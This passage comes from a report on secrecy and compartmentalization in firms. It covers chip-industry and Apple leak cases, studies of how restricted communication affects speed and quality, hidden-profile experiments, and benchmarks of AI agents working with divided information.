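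The data was useful to Tokyo Electron even though it was only part of a recipe. A rival chipmaker would need hundreds of other steps to make a 2-nanometer chip, but a company that sells etching machines mostly needs to know about etching. Baldwin and Henkel's β, which measures how much the parts depend on each other for their value, therefore differs between recipients. Dividing a recipe protects it well against someone who wants to copy the factory, but poorly if the recipient only wants one step.

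TSMC might have bought a better machine as a result. The theft directly harmed other equipment makers, which were competing for the same orders without the stolen data. Other chipmakers that bought an improved machine could also gain some of TSMC's knowledge, as happened with copper. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometer technology had reached third parties.

The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its judgment on April 27, 2026:

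| Defendant | Employer during the leak | Sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years | Rejected in July 2026 |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC | 6 years | Rejected in July 2026 |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC | 3 years | None |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC | 2 years | None |
| Lu Yi-yin, accused of destroying evidence | Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 months, suspended, and a payment of NT$1 million | Filed |
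| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Not applicable | Fine of NT$150 million, suspended | None |

Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) covers the Supreme Court's decision on the two longest sentences. The company's fine was about $4.8 million. Taipei Times reported that the court suspended the fine for three years on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC in compensation and NT$50 million to the treasury, which together equal the fine.

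Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary told Reuters that it respected the judicial process and would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). Prosecutors did not appeal its sentence either. The court had given the subsidiary credit for admitting the offense, cooperating and settling with TSMC, according to a Taiwanese report (聯合新聞網, *台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定*).

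Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026) reported that Tokyo Electron stressed the ruling had found no organizational involvement and no external leakage. This denial is compatible with the admission, because prosecutors accused the subsidiary of supervising Chen too loosely, not of sending him. According to Newsday, the judge thought Chen had mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work. A supplier can therefore gain from a secret without any of its managers asking for it, so a promise from those managers is a limited safeguard.

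### Stolen parts in Apple's supply chain

Apple's figures are unusual because they count leaks over several years. They come from David Rice's 2017 briefing, in the recording that The Outline obtained. Rice gave these numbers for thefts of *enclosures*, the metal backs of phones and laptops:

| Year | Enclosures stolen |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 387 |
| 2015 | 57, including 50 on the night of the announcement |
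| 2016 | 4, out of 65 million made |

The 2016 figure is one theft for every 16 million enclosures. Rice did not give production figures for the other two years, but only an enormous change in output could explain a 99% fall.

Enclosures were the most valuable parts to thieves because they showed more or less what Apple was about to sell. Dividing up knowledge didn't protect against that, so Apple had to stop the enclosures from leaving the building.

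Buyers advertised for parts at bus stops and in factory dormitories. Workers earned around $350 a month before overtime, and buyers usually offered them about three months' pay and sometimes as much as a year's. Workers threw parts over fences, hid them between their toes or flushed them down toilets to collect from the sewer. Once, women smuggled out 8,000 enclosures in the underwire of their bras. Many of the parts ended up in a large electronics market in Shenzhen. In 2013 Apple bought back about 19,000 enclosures before announcing the iPhone 5C and another 11,000 before shipping it.

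Apple's main defense was to search people. Rice said that 40 factories in China screened 2.7 million people a day, compared with a peak of 1.8 million a day at American airports. He also gave a yearly total of 221 million transits. The two factory figures are hard to reconcile, since 2.7 million a day would reach 221 million in 82 days. He may have been counting different things, or the daily figure may apply only to busy periods.

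He gave no figure for the cost in The Outline's account, but the cost of the workers' time can be roughly estimated. Suppose each check takes 30 seconds and an hour of work costs $2, or about $350 for a month of 175 hours. Then 221 million checks a year take about 1.8 million hours and cost $3.7 million. At 2.7 million checks a day for 300 days, the cost is $13.5 million. Guards, scanners and investigators would add to this, and would probably cost more than the workers' time. The same searches would cost far more at a company whose staff earned engineers' salaries, and they wouldn't find anything an engineer had memorized.

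Rice's figures are good evidence that searches reduced the theft of enclosures, but weak evidence about leaks in general. He was describing his own department's success to employees he wanted to persuade that the problem now lay with them. A factory can also count missing enclosures, but it has no similar way to count leaked photographs or remarks.

### Leaks from Apple's own campuses

In 2016 Apple's campuses leaked more than its supply chain for the first time. This could have happened because supply-chain leaks fell while campus leaks held steady. Rice seemed to see it this way, since he said that once the "noise" from the supply chain dropped, the company realized it had a problem in its own offices.

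The briefing mentioned two employees whom Apple had caught the year before giving information to bloggers. One had worked for its online store for a couple of years and the other on iTunes for about six. One of them had first talked to a journalist over Twitter, and the other was already friends with a reporter. Another investigation on an Apple campus took three years to find the source.

Lee Freedman, who ran Apple's investigations, said leakers looked like everyone else. Some were disgruntled, but many were excited about a product and wanted to tell somebody, or said too much when asked a question. Higher pay, which deters the self-interested leakers in Baldwin and Henkel's model, would do little to stop the enthusiasts. Compartmentalization should still help, because it limits what they know.

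Accidents can be just as damaging. In 2010 an employee left a prototype iPhone 4 in a bar, and it reached the website Gizmodo. Rice said that Apple created his group because someone had waited three weeks to report the loss. Strict punishment for leaks can encourage such delays by giving employees a reason to hide a mistake while there is still time to limit the damage.

### Files held by assemblers and data contractors

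An assembler's computers are an easier target than its factory gates, because they may hold drawings of a whole product even when the customer divides the work on it among its own teams. In April 2021 the ransomware group REvil published drawings of unreleased Apple laptops that it had stolen from the Taiwanese assembler Quanta. It demanded money first from Quanta and then from Apple. The drawings showed ports that appeared on the laptops Apple announced that October. Similar reports about Luxshare, another Apple assembler, appeared in 2026.

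AI developers similarly pay contractors to recruit people who write and grade training material for models, and the instructions for that work can reveal what a developer is trying to improve. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of these contractors, had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. In 2026 a breach at Mercor, another contractor, raised similar concerns about its clients' projects.

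Exposure does not prove that a competitor read the material or gained from it, and instructions for graders are only a small part of the recipe for a model. But a contractor with several competing clients can accumulate parts of several recipes, as the Korean equipment supplier did. A developer that divided a project among its own AI agents would lose some of the benefit of dividing it if one contractor held documents from all the parts.

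### The routes compared

The cases follow six routes:

| Route | Case | What got out | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer with a view of the whole copies it | Samsung and CXMT | A plan of about 600 steps | A server search in another case, about six years later |
| A supplier passes on what a customer taught it | SK Hynix's partner company | Cleaning recipes and a gate process | A tip from the intelligence service |
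| A supplier's employee asks former colleagues | TSMC and Tokyo Electron | Data on parts of the 2-nanometer process | An internal investigation, about two years after it began |
| Workers carry out a part | Apple's factories | The appearance of a product | Apple's security checks and parts for sale |
| Employees talk to outsiders | Apple's campuses | Facts about unreleased products | Published stories |
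| Outsiders reach files at another firm | Quanta, Luxshare, Scale AI, Mercor | Product drawings or project documents | Extortion demands, journalists or the firms themselves |

The Samsung case is the only one in which a single person is known to have taken almost a whole recipe. It fits the worked example, in which five integrators accounted for nearly all the risk of a full leak, but one case can't confirm the percentage. Other staff can also pose a risk. Once CXMT had the recipe, it still needed specialists to make it work, so a former employee who knew only one step could be worth hiring.

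In four of the six routes, an outside firm either held the secret or employed someone who wanted it. An internal need-to-know rule has little effect on these routes, because the supplier usually received the information for a legitimate purpose. A customer can divide the work among several suppliers, as Apple did with the iPhone's chips, but then it has to find the faults that occur between their parts. Or it can do more of the work itself, which is expensive and loses the supplier's expertise.

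Most of the methods were crude. Park used a pen, and Chen Li-ming photographed somebody else's screen with a phone. They may have chosen these methods because the controls on copying files worked, or just because they were convenient. Either way, the controls affected how the information left more than whether it left. Limiting what Park could read would have greatly reduced what Park could write down, but somebody had to read the plan for Samsung to develop the process.

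### Undetected leaks and the missing comparison

South Korea's prosecution service counted 117 overseas leaks of industrial technology over six years, 36 of them involving national core technologies. Nobody knows how many leaks went undiscovered. The true total would be 234 if the authorities discover half of all leaks, and 1,170 if they discover a tenth. The Samsung case suggests that chance plays a large part in discovery. If CXMT's staff had obeyed Park and not taken photographs, and if Kim had not been a suspect in a different case, the notebook might still be unknown.

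Comparing companies' leak records is also risky because companies may detect different shares of their leaks. Suppose an open company has ten leaks and discovers half of them. A compartmentalized company has only five, but it discovers all of them because it records who opens each file. Both records show five leaks, even though compartmentalization has halved the real number. Compartmentalization can also look more effective than it is, if people in separate teams are less likely to notice a colleague behaving strangely.

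The cases also don't show what would have leaked without compartments. TSMC's database denied Chen Wei-chieh access under his own name, but he found a way around the restriction. Other engineers may have wanted the same data and given up when they were denied access, but they would not appear in any court record. Apple's figures come closest to a before-and-after comparison, but Apple changed how it guarded its factories, where workers had access to the enclosures both before and after.

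A company could answer part of the question from its own files. Samsung, for example, could publish how many people were able to open the full plan in 2016 and how many of them later joined a competitor. Outsiders could then compare the one known theft with the number of people who had the opportunity. Samsung has declined to comment on the case.

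## Studies of firms: what restricted communication does to speed and quality

Firms record delays and faulty products whether or not they keep secrets, so the harm that restricted communication does to speed and quality should be easier to study than leaks. But researchers who study secrecy have rarely seen those records, and their few studies measure the harm only weakly. A few other studies have good measures, but they cover projects where people failed to communicate for reasons other than secrecy.

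### Delay at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories

For *Knowledge protection in firms*, researchers interviewed five people at one Hewlett-Packard site: the laboratory director, a senior research manager, two research engineers, and an officer who worked with another part of the company. The staff's emphasis on delay surprised the researchers, who had expected to hear that security rules led to bad decisions or less creative work.

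The research manager described a software project whose members had to share source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. A thief with the source code could reproduce or alter the software, so the project put identifying tags in each person's copy. HP could then trace a leak to one of the few copies it had handed out. Several interviewees thought this worked well, but people had to wait for their tagged copies, and the project took longer to finish.

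The researchers give no figure for the delay, but an example with invented numbers shows when such a delay would be worth accepting. Suppose a firm expects to be 12 months ahead of its rivals, and a leak would cut that lead by six months. The project has ten handovers, and each waits three working days for tagging or approval, so the product comes out six weeks late. To make up for that certain loss, the rules must prevent a leak that would otherwise have had about a 23% chance of happening, since 23% of six months is roughly six weeks.

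The researchers point out that this puts secrecy and lead time, two of the protections firms favor most, in conflict. A six-week delay matters more to a computer maker protecting its lead than to a chipmaker protecting a long-lived process.

Delay may also come up most often because it is the easiest cost to notice. An engineer knows a file took a week to arrive, but can't know what a colleague would have suggested after seeing it. Andreicovici and colleagues found in their study of trade secret laws that decisions improved when firms shared more information between their sites, so restrictions can probably harm decisions even when nobody complains.

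HP's staff could also make exceptions to the rules when it mattered. One engineer said they would tell a colleague something they were not supposed to reveal if it would prevent a serious mistake, and explain why they were doing so. The engineer would never do this for someone outside the company, however badly the silence affected that person. The same restrictions might lead to many more mistakes at a company where people were afraid to make such exceptions.

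A researcher who couldn't have a piece of information could also informally ask a colleague how to request it through an approved channel. This was harder at a distance. In HP's services business, where most people worked from home, managers held information centrally and passed it on as they thought appropriate. HP also worked with researchers in a developing country whose rules required them to encrypt electronic messages, while HP's auditing rules favored unencrypted ones. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they caused delays and extra work.

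Five interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The lab director gave the researchers access, and all five interviewees were information security experts who still worked for the company. HP Labs was also fairly open, so their experience is little evidence of how long people would wait, or how much they would get wrong, in a laboratory that restricted communication between most of its teams.

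### Audit trails instead of walls

The director said HP Labs had decided several years earlier to keep as much information as possible open to everyone in the laboratory, because the exchange of ideas outweighed the risk. Most exceptions concerned clients and partners. The laboratory kept government material on computers with no network connection and destroyed it as soon as it could.

For everything else, HP Labs relied on trust, training and an *audit trail*, a record of who has looked at what. Unlike a wall, an audit trail lets employees read a document but makes it likely that the company will find out if they misuse it. Colleagues can still help each other, and nobody has to guess in advance which engineer will need which fact. But the source code project shows that an audit trail can also cause delays, and the liaison officer said that auditing led people not to pass on certain information.

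An audit trail only deters people who expect the company to identify them and who have something to lose. The interviewees thought that anyone responsible for a serious breach would lose their job at HP and have trouble finding work at similar companies. That should worry someone who hopes for a long career in the industry, but it would do less to stop someone who talks out of enthusiasm or whose new employer is in a country where their reputation doesn't matter.

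The leaks in the chip industry show other limits. Park copied Samsung's plan into a notebook by hand, so a tag in the original file would not have appeared in his copy. Chen Wei-chieh read TSMC's data through his colleagues' accounts, so the access records would at first have pointed to them instead of him.

Even an accurate record of what was taken may come too late. Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, sued Uber in February 2017, months after Uber had bought a company started by Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo employee. Waymo alleged that he had taken more than 14,000 documents, totaling 9.7 gigabytes, a few weeks before he left to start that company.

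Firms can use walls and audit trails together. The tagged source code was protected by both, since only people on the project received a copy and each copy was traceable. A firm mostly has to decide where to use each. An audit trail suits information that many people need and that a thief would have to copy in bulk, while a wall is better for a fact that someone could remember and repeat in one sentence.

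### Isolation, status and stress

Secrecy may also slow work indirectly, by making people unhappy or driving them away. In *Secrets at work*, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) used surveys and experiments with more than 12,000 participants in total to study how it feels to keep an employer's secret. They found that it makes people feel more isolated, which was associated with more stress, but also gives them a sense of status, which was associated with finding their work more meaningful.

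In the experiment closest to compartmentalization, Slepian and colleagues asked some full-time employees to recall a secret they had to keep only from people outside the organization, and others to recall one they also had to keep from some of their colleagues. The second group felt more isolated, with an average score of 2.78 compared with 2.34 for the first, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The groups did not differ significantly in stress, status or meaning. Slepian and colleagues called this comparison exploratory, and a single result of that size is too weak for a company to rely on. But it is consistent with Andy Grignon's memory of how the doors that appeared at Apple felt to those left outside, and it suggests that the people inside may dislike them too.

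Their largest study used a survey of American federal employees. About a third of the 8,419 in the sample had access to national security secrets or had recently had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. These employees reported slightly more stress than the rest (about 0.06 points on a five-point scale) and more meaningful work (about 0.13 points). Job satisfaction did not differ consistently between the two groups. Differences this small would be hard to notice in any one office.

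*Office Confidential* (Harrison, 2024) reports that Halevy suggested giving people who share a secret more time together. Apple's first iPhone team had that time together by accident, because its members shared a locked floor and mostly socialized with each other.

None of these studies measured how fast or how well anyone worked. Employees who keep secrets may do less because they feel isolated or more because they feel important, so the results don't show whether secrecy would raise or lower productivity. The results also apply only to human employees, who might quit, and a company can't assume that AI agents feel the same stress or pride.

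### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The best evidence that secrecy itself affects invention comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office ordered applicants to keep the inventions in more than 11,000 patent applications secret so that enemies could not use them. The office also withheld patents on these inventions. It cancelled the orders all at once at the end of the war.

Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that firms that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the kinds of technology the orders covered. The change lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. Some firms temporarily stopped patenting, and the effect was strongest in firms that had no part in the wartime research effort, according to Gross's summary. Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for a long time. Firms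 could not sell products based on an invention while its order was in force.

Part of this has little to do with communication. A firm under an order lost its patent rights as well as its freedom to talk, and might have left the field because it could no longer make money there. The drop in citations is better evidence that hidden work is harder to build on. It isn't conclusive, because the government did not choose inventions at random, and military inventions may have had fewer uses after the war anyway.

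The orders kept inventions from other firms, whereas compartmentalization keeps them from other teams in the same firm. The harm should be of the same kind, since engineers can't improve on something they have never heard of. But it should be smaller inside a firm, because a team at Apple could eventually learn about a colleague's work if an executive thought it useful, and no one oversaw all of American industry in that way.

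### Missing conversations, whatever the cause

There are much better measurements of projects in which teams simply failed to talk to each other. In *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004) studied the design of a Pratt & Whitney jet engine. They mapped how its 54 main components depended on one another and asked each component's design team which other teams it had dealt with.

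The map had 569 interfaces, places where the design of one component depended on that of another. The teams had discussed 341 of these but not the other 228, or 40%. They were more likely to miss an interface between components in different systems of the engine. Some of the missing conversations were probably unnecessary, because the dependency was weak or the teams knew it from earlier engines. The researchers did not trace delays or faults to the rest, so the 40% isn't an error rate. It does show that many interfaces can go undiscussed even when nobody is trying to keep teams apart.

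The opposite mismatch matters even more for need-to-know rules. In 82 of the 423 pairings in which teams talked (about 19%), the map showed no interface between their components. If the company had used the map to decide who needed to speak to whom, it would have forbidden these exchanges, which its engineers chose to have. Some may have been a waste of time, but others may have concerned a dependency that the experts who drew the map did not know about.

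In *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality in Complex Product Development*, Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) studied a large car company. They compared the links between a vehicle's subsystems with the links between the engineers who worked on them, and called any shortfall in the engineers' links a *coordination deficit*. Subsystems with larger deficits had more quality problems, as measured by warranty claims.

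They also found that quality was worst in subsystems with a moderate number of connections to the rest of the vehicle. The most connected ones did better, probably because everyone knew they were difficult and gave them more attention. A firm that compartmentalizes development could make the same mistake. It will usually appoint an integrator for an obviously central part, such as a phone's processor, but overlook a part with only a few important connections.

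Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied more than 3,400 *binaries* (separate files of finished code) in Microsoft's Windows Vista. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, they tried to predict from facts about the organization alone which binaries would fail after release. These facts included how many engineers had changed a binary, how many of them had since left, and how far up the hierarchy one had to go to find a manager responsible for most of the changes.

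Of the binaries that their model predicted would fail, 86.2% did, and the model identified 84.0% of all the binaries that failed. It did better than models based on the complexity of the code, how much of it had changed, or how many bugs testers had found before the release.

Scattered responsibility may not have caused the faults, because difficult code also attracts more engineers from more departments. The model can predict failures well without showing that a reorganization would prevent them. For secrecy, the most relevant measure may be the number of engineers who had left. Departing employees take unwritten knowledge with them, and restricting communication between two teams has a similar effect even while everyone is still employed.

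Sosa and the other researchers were all testing versions of an older idea, the *mirroring hypothesis*, which holds that the ties between people in an organization will match the technical dependencies in what they make. If two parts affect each other, the people who design them will talk, sit together or work for the same firm. *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 empirical studies and found that the pattern is common within and between firms, but not universal.

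The main exceptions were open collaborative projects such as open-source software, where people who live far apart and work for different employers write closely connected code. They can do this with little direct conversation because everybody can read all of the code and the discussions about it. A compartmentalized firm restricts both conversation and access to the work, so these projects don't show that interdependent work needs little communication in such a firm.

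Colfer and Baldwin also thought that firms in fast-changing fields do better when they know more than their own part of the work requires, because a change in technology can create new dependencies. A firm with strict compartments can follow the mirroring pattern perfectly and still have trouble when the product changes, because its divisions match the dependencies of the last design. Employees who know only their own part are less able to notice that the next design has different dependencies.

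None of these four studies isolates the effect of secrecy, and deliberate compartments could do either more or less harm than accidental gaps in communication. They could do less because a manager who sets up a compartment knows where its boundary is and can ask an integrator to watch the parts on both sides. But engineers on either side of that boundary may need weeks to get permission to talk, if they realize they have a reason to ask, while an engineer in an open firm who discovers a gap can close it by walking over to someone's desk.

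### Where dividing the work succeeded

Some firms do divide research successfully. Zhao (2006), in *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, asked why multinational companies were opening research laboratories in countries such as China and India, where the law did little to stop imitators. In the summer of 2002, Zhao interviewed researchers and managers at major foreign-owned laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. Most weren't very worried about theft.

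They gave two reasons. Some said that imitators "don't have the ability to steal", because the work drew on expertise that the company had built up over years. Others doubted that anyone would want to. Intel's laboratory wrote software that worked only with Intel's chips. Microsoft's laboratory developed a tool that automatically edited home videos, and the company included it in a program that came with Windows. A thief could have taken an algorithm or some test results, but there was seldom a finished product to take. One laboratory called this kind of work "carved-out expertise".

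Zhao models the idea with a ratio, δ, which is the value of two technologies sold separately divided by their value together. If each is worth 10 on its own and the two are worth 100 together, δ is 0.2. If one leaks, the company loses the 10 it was worth separately, but most of the remaining value is safe as long as the other stays secret. δ is close to Baldwin and Henkel's β, except that a low δ is good for the company. The model also includes the cost of organizing the work across borders, and the arrangement is worthwhile only if that cost is fairly low.

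To see whether the pattern was general, Zhao examined patents from 1,567 American firms, 227 of which had used inventors in countries with weak protection. Zhao measured how often a firm's later patents cited its own earlier ones, a sign that the firm had used the technology internally. In a 2003 draft of the study, patents from countries with weak protection were about 25% more likely to receive such citations than the same firms' patents from other foreign countries. This is consistent with firms sending out pieces that were useful mainly to themselves. Zhao acknowledged that it could also mean inventors in less developed countries depended more on the parent company's knowledge.

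Quan and Chesbrough (2010), in *Hierarchical Segmentation of R&D Process and Intellectual Property Protection*, reached a similar conclusion from a small survey and three case studies in China. They found that dividing research into levels could protect it effectively, and that this was easier for the many information technology companies whose research was already modular. Quan had described the levels in an earlier talk, summarized in Stanford APARC's *MNC R&D Labs in China*. Companies did most "core" research in developed countries and gave "peripheral" research to laboratories in developing ones. They sorted projects by how much value the technology added and by how easy and how important it was to protect.

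Several features of these projects made them separable:

- The company already knew how the piece would fit in. A team could write software for an Intel chip from a description of how the chip behaved, without knowing how to manufacture it.
- Someone elsewhere, usually at headquarters, combined the results.
- The company could choose which projects to send. It did not have to divide one project that everybody in it needed to understand.
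- It could change its mind. When a project came close to being a product, some companies moved it out of China or watched it more closely.

Zhao expected the strategy to work less well in older industries, where research is harder to break up and relies more on knowledge from the surrounding area.

The laboratories also communicated a great deal with the rest of the company, through regular meetings and conference calls with headquarters and joint projects with other laboratories. In the draft, 62% of patents with an inventor in a country with weak protection also had an inventor from another country, compared with 44% for other foreign countries. Zhao thought cheaper communication was one reason companies could now divide research this way. The cases are good evidence for giving people separate tasks, but they don't show that a company can also stop those people from talking to the rest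 of the project. Companies may have limited what the laboratories could learn about the core technology, but neither Zhao's patent measure nor Quan and Chesbrough's findings measure any harm this did to the work.

It is also unclear how much of the protection came from dividing the work, because nobody counted the leaks from divided and undivided projects. In interviews for the National Academies' *Protecting and Capitalizing on Intellectual Property and the Types of Research Conducted*, research managers often said that good relations with local authorities were very important for protecting intellectual property in China.

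The first of the two reasons Zhao heard is much weaker now, because Chinese companies have become much more capable since 2002 and CXMT showed that a new company can hire the expertise it lacks. The law has also changed, but less decisively. *Managing Intellectual Property in China* (Sun, Wang and Zhao, 2025) describes significant progress in legislation and enforcement, although many of the studies it reviews still describe the protection as relatively weak, and trade secrets remain hard to enforce. The second reason has weakened less, because software that runs only on one company's chips is still of little use to anyone who can't make or buy the chips.

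### Duplicated effort, which almost nobody counts

The studies differ in whether they isolate secrecy and in what they measure:

| Study | Was secrecy the cause? | Measure of cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge protection in firms* | Yes, within a firm | Delay, as staff described it |
| Slepian and colleagues | Yes, partly within firms | Employees' feelings |
| Gross | Yes, between firms | Patents and citations |
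| Sosa and colleagues | No | Interfaces that teams did not discuss |
| Gokpinar and colleagues | No | Faults, from warranty claims |
| Nagappan and colleagues | No | Faults after release |
| Colfer and Baldwin | No | None; they compared organizations with products |
| Zhao | Partly; firms divided tasks to protect them | None; citations showed where firms used the work |
| Quan and Chesbrough | Partly; firms divided tasks to protect them | None; they studied protection |

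The studies that isolate secrecy don't measure faults, and those that measure faults don't isolate secrecy. None of them counts duplicated effort.

Gross comes nearest to measuring duplicated work. An engineer in 1943 who reinvented something already in a secret patent application would have duplicated effort, but could not have cited a document they had never seen. The repetition would therefore look the same in the citations as a lack of interest. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* summarizes the result as less follow-on invention, which leaves out any work that people did twice.

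Duplicated work is hard to count because someone has to compare two projects to find it. In a compartmentalized firm, that person would be an integrator with access to both, who could often have prevented the duplication. There should therefore be less duplication where the firm is best able to measure it. If no one has access to both projects, two teams can solve the same problem and each report a success.

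The waste could still be large, and it should grow quickly with the number of secret projects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any two projects have a 2% chance of both doing the same month-long piece of work. Twenty projects form 190 pairs, so the firm can expect to waste about four months of work, while forty projects form 780 pairs and waste almost 16 months on average. The waste would probably be greater if all forty teams developed phones than if they were divided among phones, films and payment software.

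A firm could measure duplicated work after a launch, when the product no longer needs to be secret. It could ask the teams to compare their test equipment, software and abandoned approaches, and count what more than one team had bought, built or tried. Comparing the abandoned approaches would be most useful, since another team may be about to try them.

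## Controlled experiments: human groups and AI agents with divided information

In a real firm, secrecy is hard to separate from the other reasons people fail to talk. An experimenter can separate them by giving the same problem to two sets of groups, one in which every member gets all the facts and one in which each member gets only some. Psychologists have done this with people since the 1980s, and computer scientists now do it with AI agents.

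### Hidden profiles

Suppose three colleagues have to choose between candidates A and B. They know these facts, in an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong:

| Fact | Favors | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | All three |
| a2 | A | Only X |
| a3 | A | Only Y |
| a4 | A | Only Z |
| b1, b2 and b3 | B | All three |

Each colleague knows three facts in favor of B and two in favor of A, so each prefers B. But altogether there are four facts in favor of A. They can find this out only by pooling a2, a3 and a4, each of which only one person knows. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*.

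Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used a simulated political caucus to test how well groups combine information divided among their members. Students read descriptions of the candidates, then discussed them in groups and chose one. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member had only part of it, about 18% did, although each group together still had all of it. Most groups chose the candidate their members had mostly preferred before the discussion.

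Stasser and Titus explained this as biased sampling. Discussions tend to cover facts that everyone knows and facts that support what people already think. Simple probability explains much of the first tendency. If each of the three colleagues has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all three know has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of coming up, compared with 40% for a fact only one of them knows. On average the discussion will include about 2.0 facts for A and 2.4 for B, so it will seem to confirm B, the wrong choice.

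*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. If that figure compares odds, as is usual in meta-analyses, then when fully informed groups solve a problem 70% of the time, divided groups solve it about 23% of the time. Groups did better when they mentioned more of their unshared facts. Talking in person worked no better than communicating by computer.

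Mentioning a fact does not guarantee that the group will give it enough weight. A colleague who already prefers B can hear a2, a3 and a4 and decide that none of them matters much. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) reviewed more than 25 years of this research and concluded that groups need to both discuss and process information thoroughly and without much bias.

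Yield engineers in chip factories face a similar problem, but the experimenters chose the facts so that each member's share favored the wrong answer. The way a company divides its information will usually be less misleading, so the eightfold drop is a poor estimate of the harm compartments do. Many of the groups were also made up of students who had just met, while colleagues on a long project have time to learn who knows what.

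### When separation helped

Some experiments have found an advantage in keeping people apart. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports a programming contest in which 733 participants worked on a computational biology problem. Some could see and reuse each other's intermediate solutions, while others worked in secret until the end.

Fewer people took part under the open rule, and they put in less effort, presumably because rivals could copy their submissions. Their solutions were still better on average, because they concentrated on the approaches that were already working. Openness therefore helped most with improving a good idea, while the people who worked in secret tried a wider range of approaches. Salaried employees might not lose motivation in the same way, because they get paid even if a colleague builds on their work.

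In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested a compromise between constant interaction and none. Groups of three tried to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Members of some groups always saw each other's latest routes, members of others never did, and the rest saw them only in some rounds.

People who never saw each other's routes found the best route fairly often, but their average route was poor. People who always saw them had a better average but found the best route less often, because they explored less. Groups with intermittent contact did well on both measures. Their routes improved most in rounds when they saw each other's work after a period apart.

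This supports something like the weekly meetings of Apple's camera teams more than permanent lockdown rooms. It also suggests that some duplicated effort is worthwhile if the teams eventually compare their results.

However, everyone in these two experiments had the whole problem, and keeping them apart preserved a variety of answers. A need-to-know rule withholds parts of the problem itself. An etching engineer who doesn't know how thick the film is, for example, is missing a number rather than exploring an alternative approach.

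### How much AI agents lose

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for each of 30 computing tasks equally among the AI agents in a team. Teams had 2 to 100 agents, all copies of one model. Each agent could see only its own portion of the data but could tell the others about it. For comparison, a single agent did the tasks with all the data.

The tasks came in three groups, which differed in how much the portions depended on each other:

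- In *aggregation* tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent can work on its own portion and send in one result.
- In *neighbor* tasks, such as keeping a running total, each agent mostly needs results from the agents next to it.
- In *global* tasks, such as sorting a long list, any portion may affect any other.

Liu and colleagues defined *relative coordination cost* as 1 minus the team's success rate divided by the single agent's success rate. On the global tasks, for example, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time, while teams of two succeeded 41% of the time. The cost is 1 − 41/80, or 49%, so dividing the data lost about half of what one agent could do. The model's other results follow the same pattern:

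| Tasks | One agent alone | Team of 2 | Cost | One agent alone, more data | Team of 50 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% |
| Neighbor | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80% |
| Global | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 100% |

The penalty for dividing information rises with interdependence, as it did in the porcelain factory. With two agents, it is about three times as high for global tasks as for aggregation tasks, even though global tasks are only moderately harder for a single agent.

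The figures for 50 agents are harder to interpret because the total amount of data grew with the size of the team, so the single agent also did poorly. The 100% drop means that success fell from 26.7% with a single agent to zero with the team. A company would be unlikely to use either method for a task that a single agent fails about three times out of four.

In *The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing puzzles that one agent could usually solve. They gave two copies of a model different views of the same puzzle, neither of which was enough to solve it, and let them exchange messages. They tested 11 models on 32 puzzles, with 50 attempts at each.

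On average, pairs scored 28% lower than a single agent with the whole puzzle. They scored 44% lower on mazes and other spatial puzzles, 24% lower on questions about relationships in family trees and networks, and 15% lower on scheduling, seating and similar puzzles. The weakest models lost about half their score. GPT-5, one of the strongest, averaged 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, a loss of about 6%. On the scheduling group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone.

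GPT-5's loss of only 6% is encouraging for a company that wants to divide work among strong agents, but it was measured on pairs solving short puzzles. In the table above, the cost of the aggregation tasks was three times as high with 50 agents as with 2. Nobody has shown that the loss would stay small in a team of fifty, or in research that lasts for weeks.

### Failures with every fact within reach

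Agents in both tests often failed even after exchanging plenty of information. Liu and colleagues classified a set of runs by what went wrong, and some runs had more than one problem. In 37% of these runs, at least one agent answered before hearing from enough of the others, in one case after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 30%, the agents could not agree, and in 29%, an agent had all the data but miscalculated.

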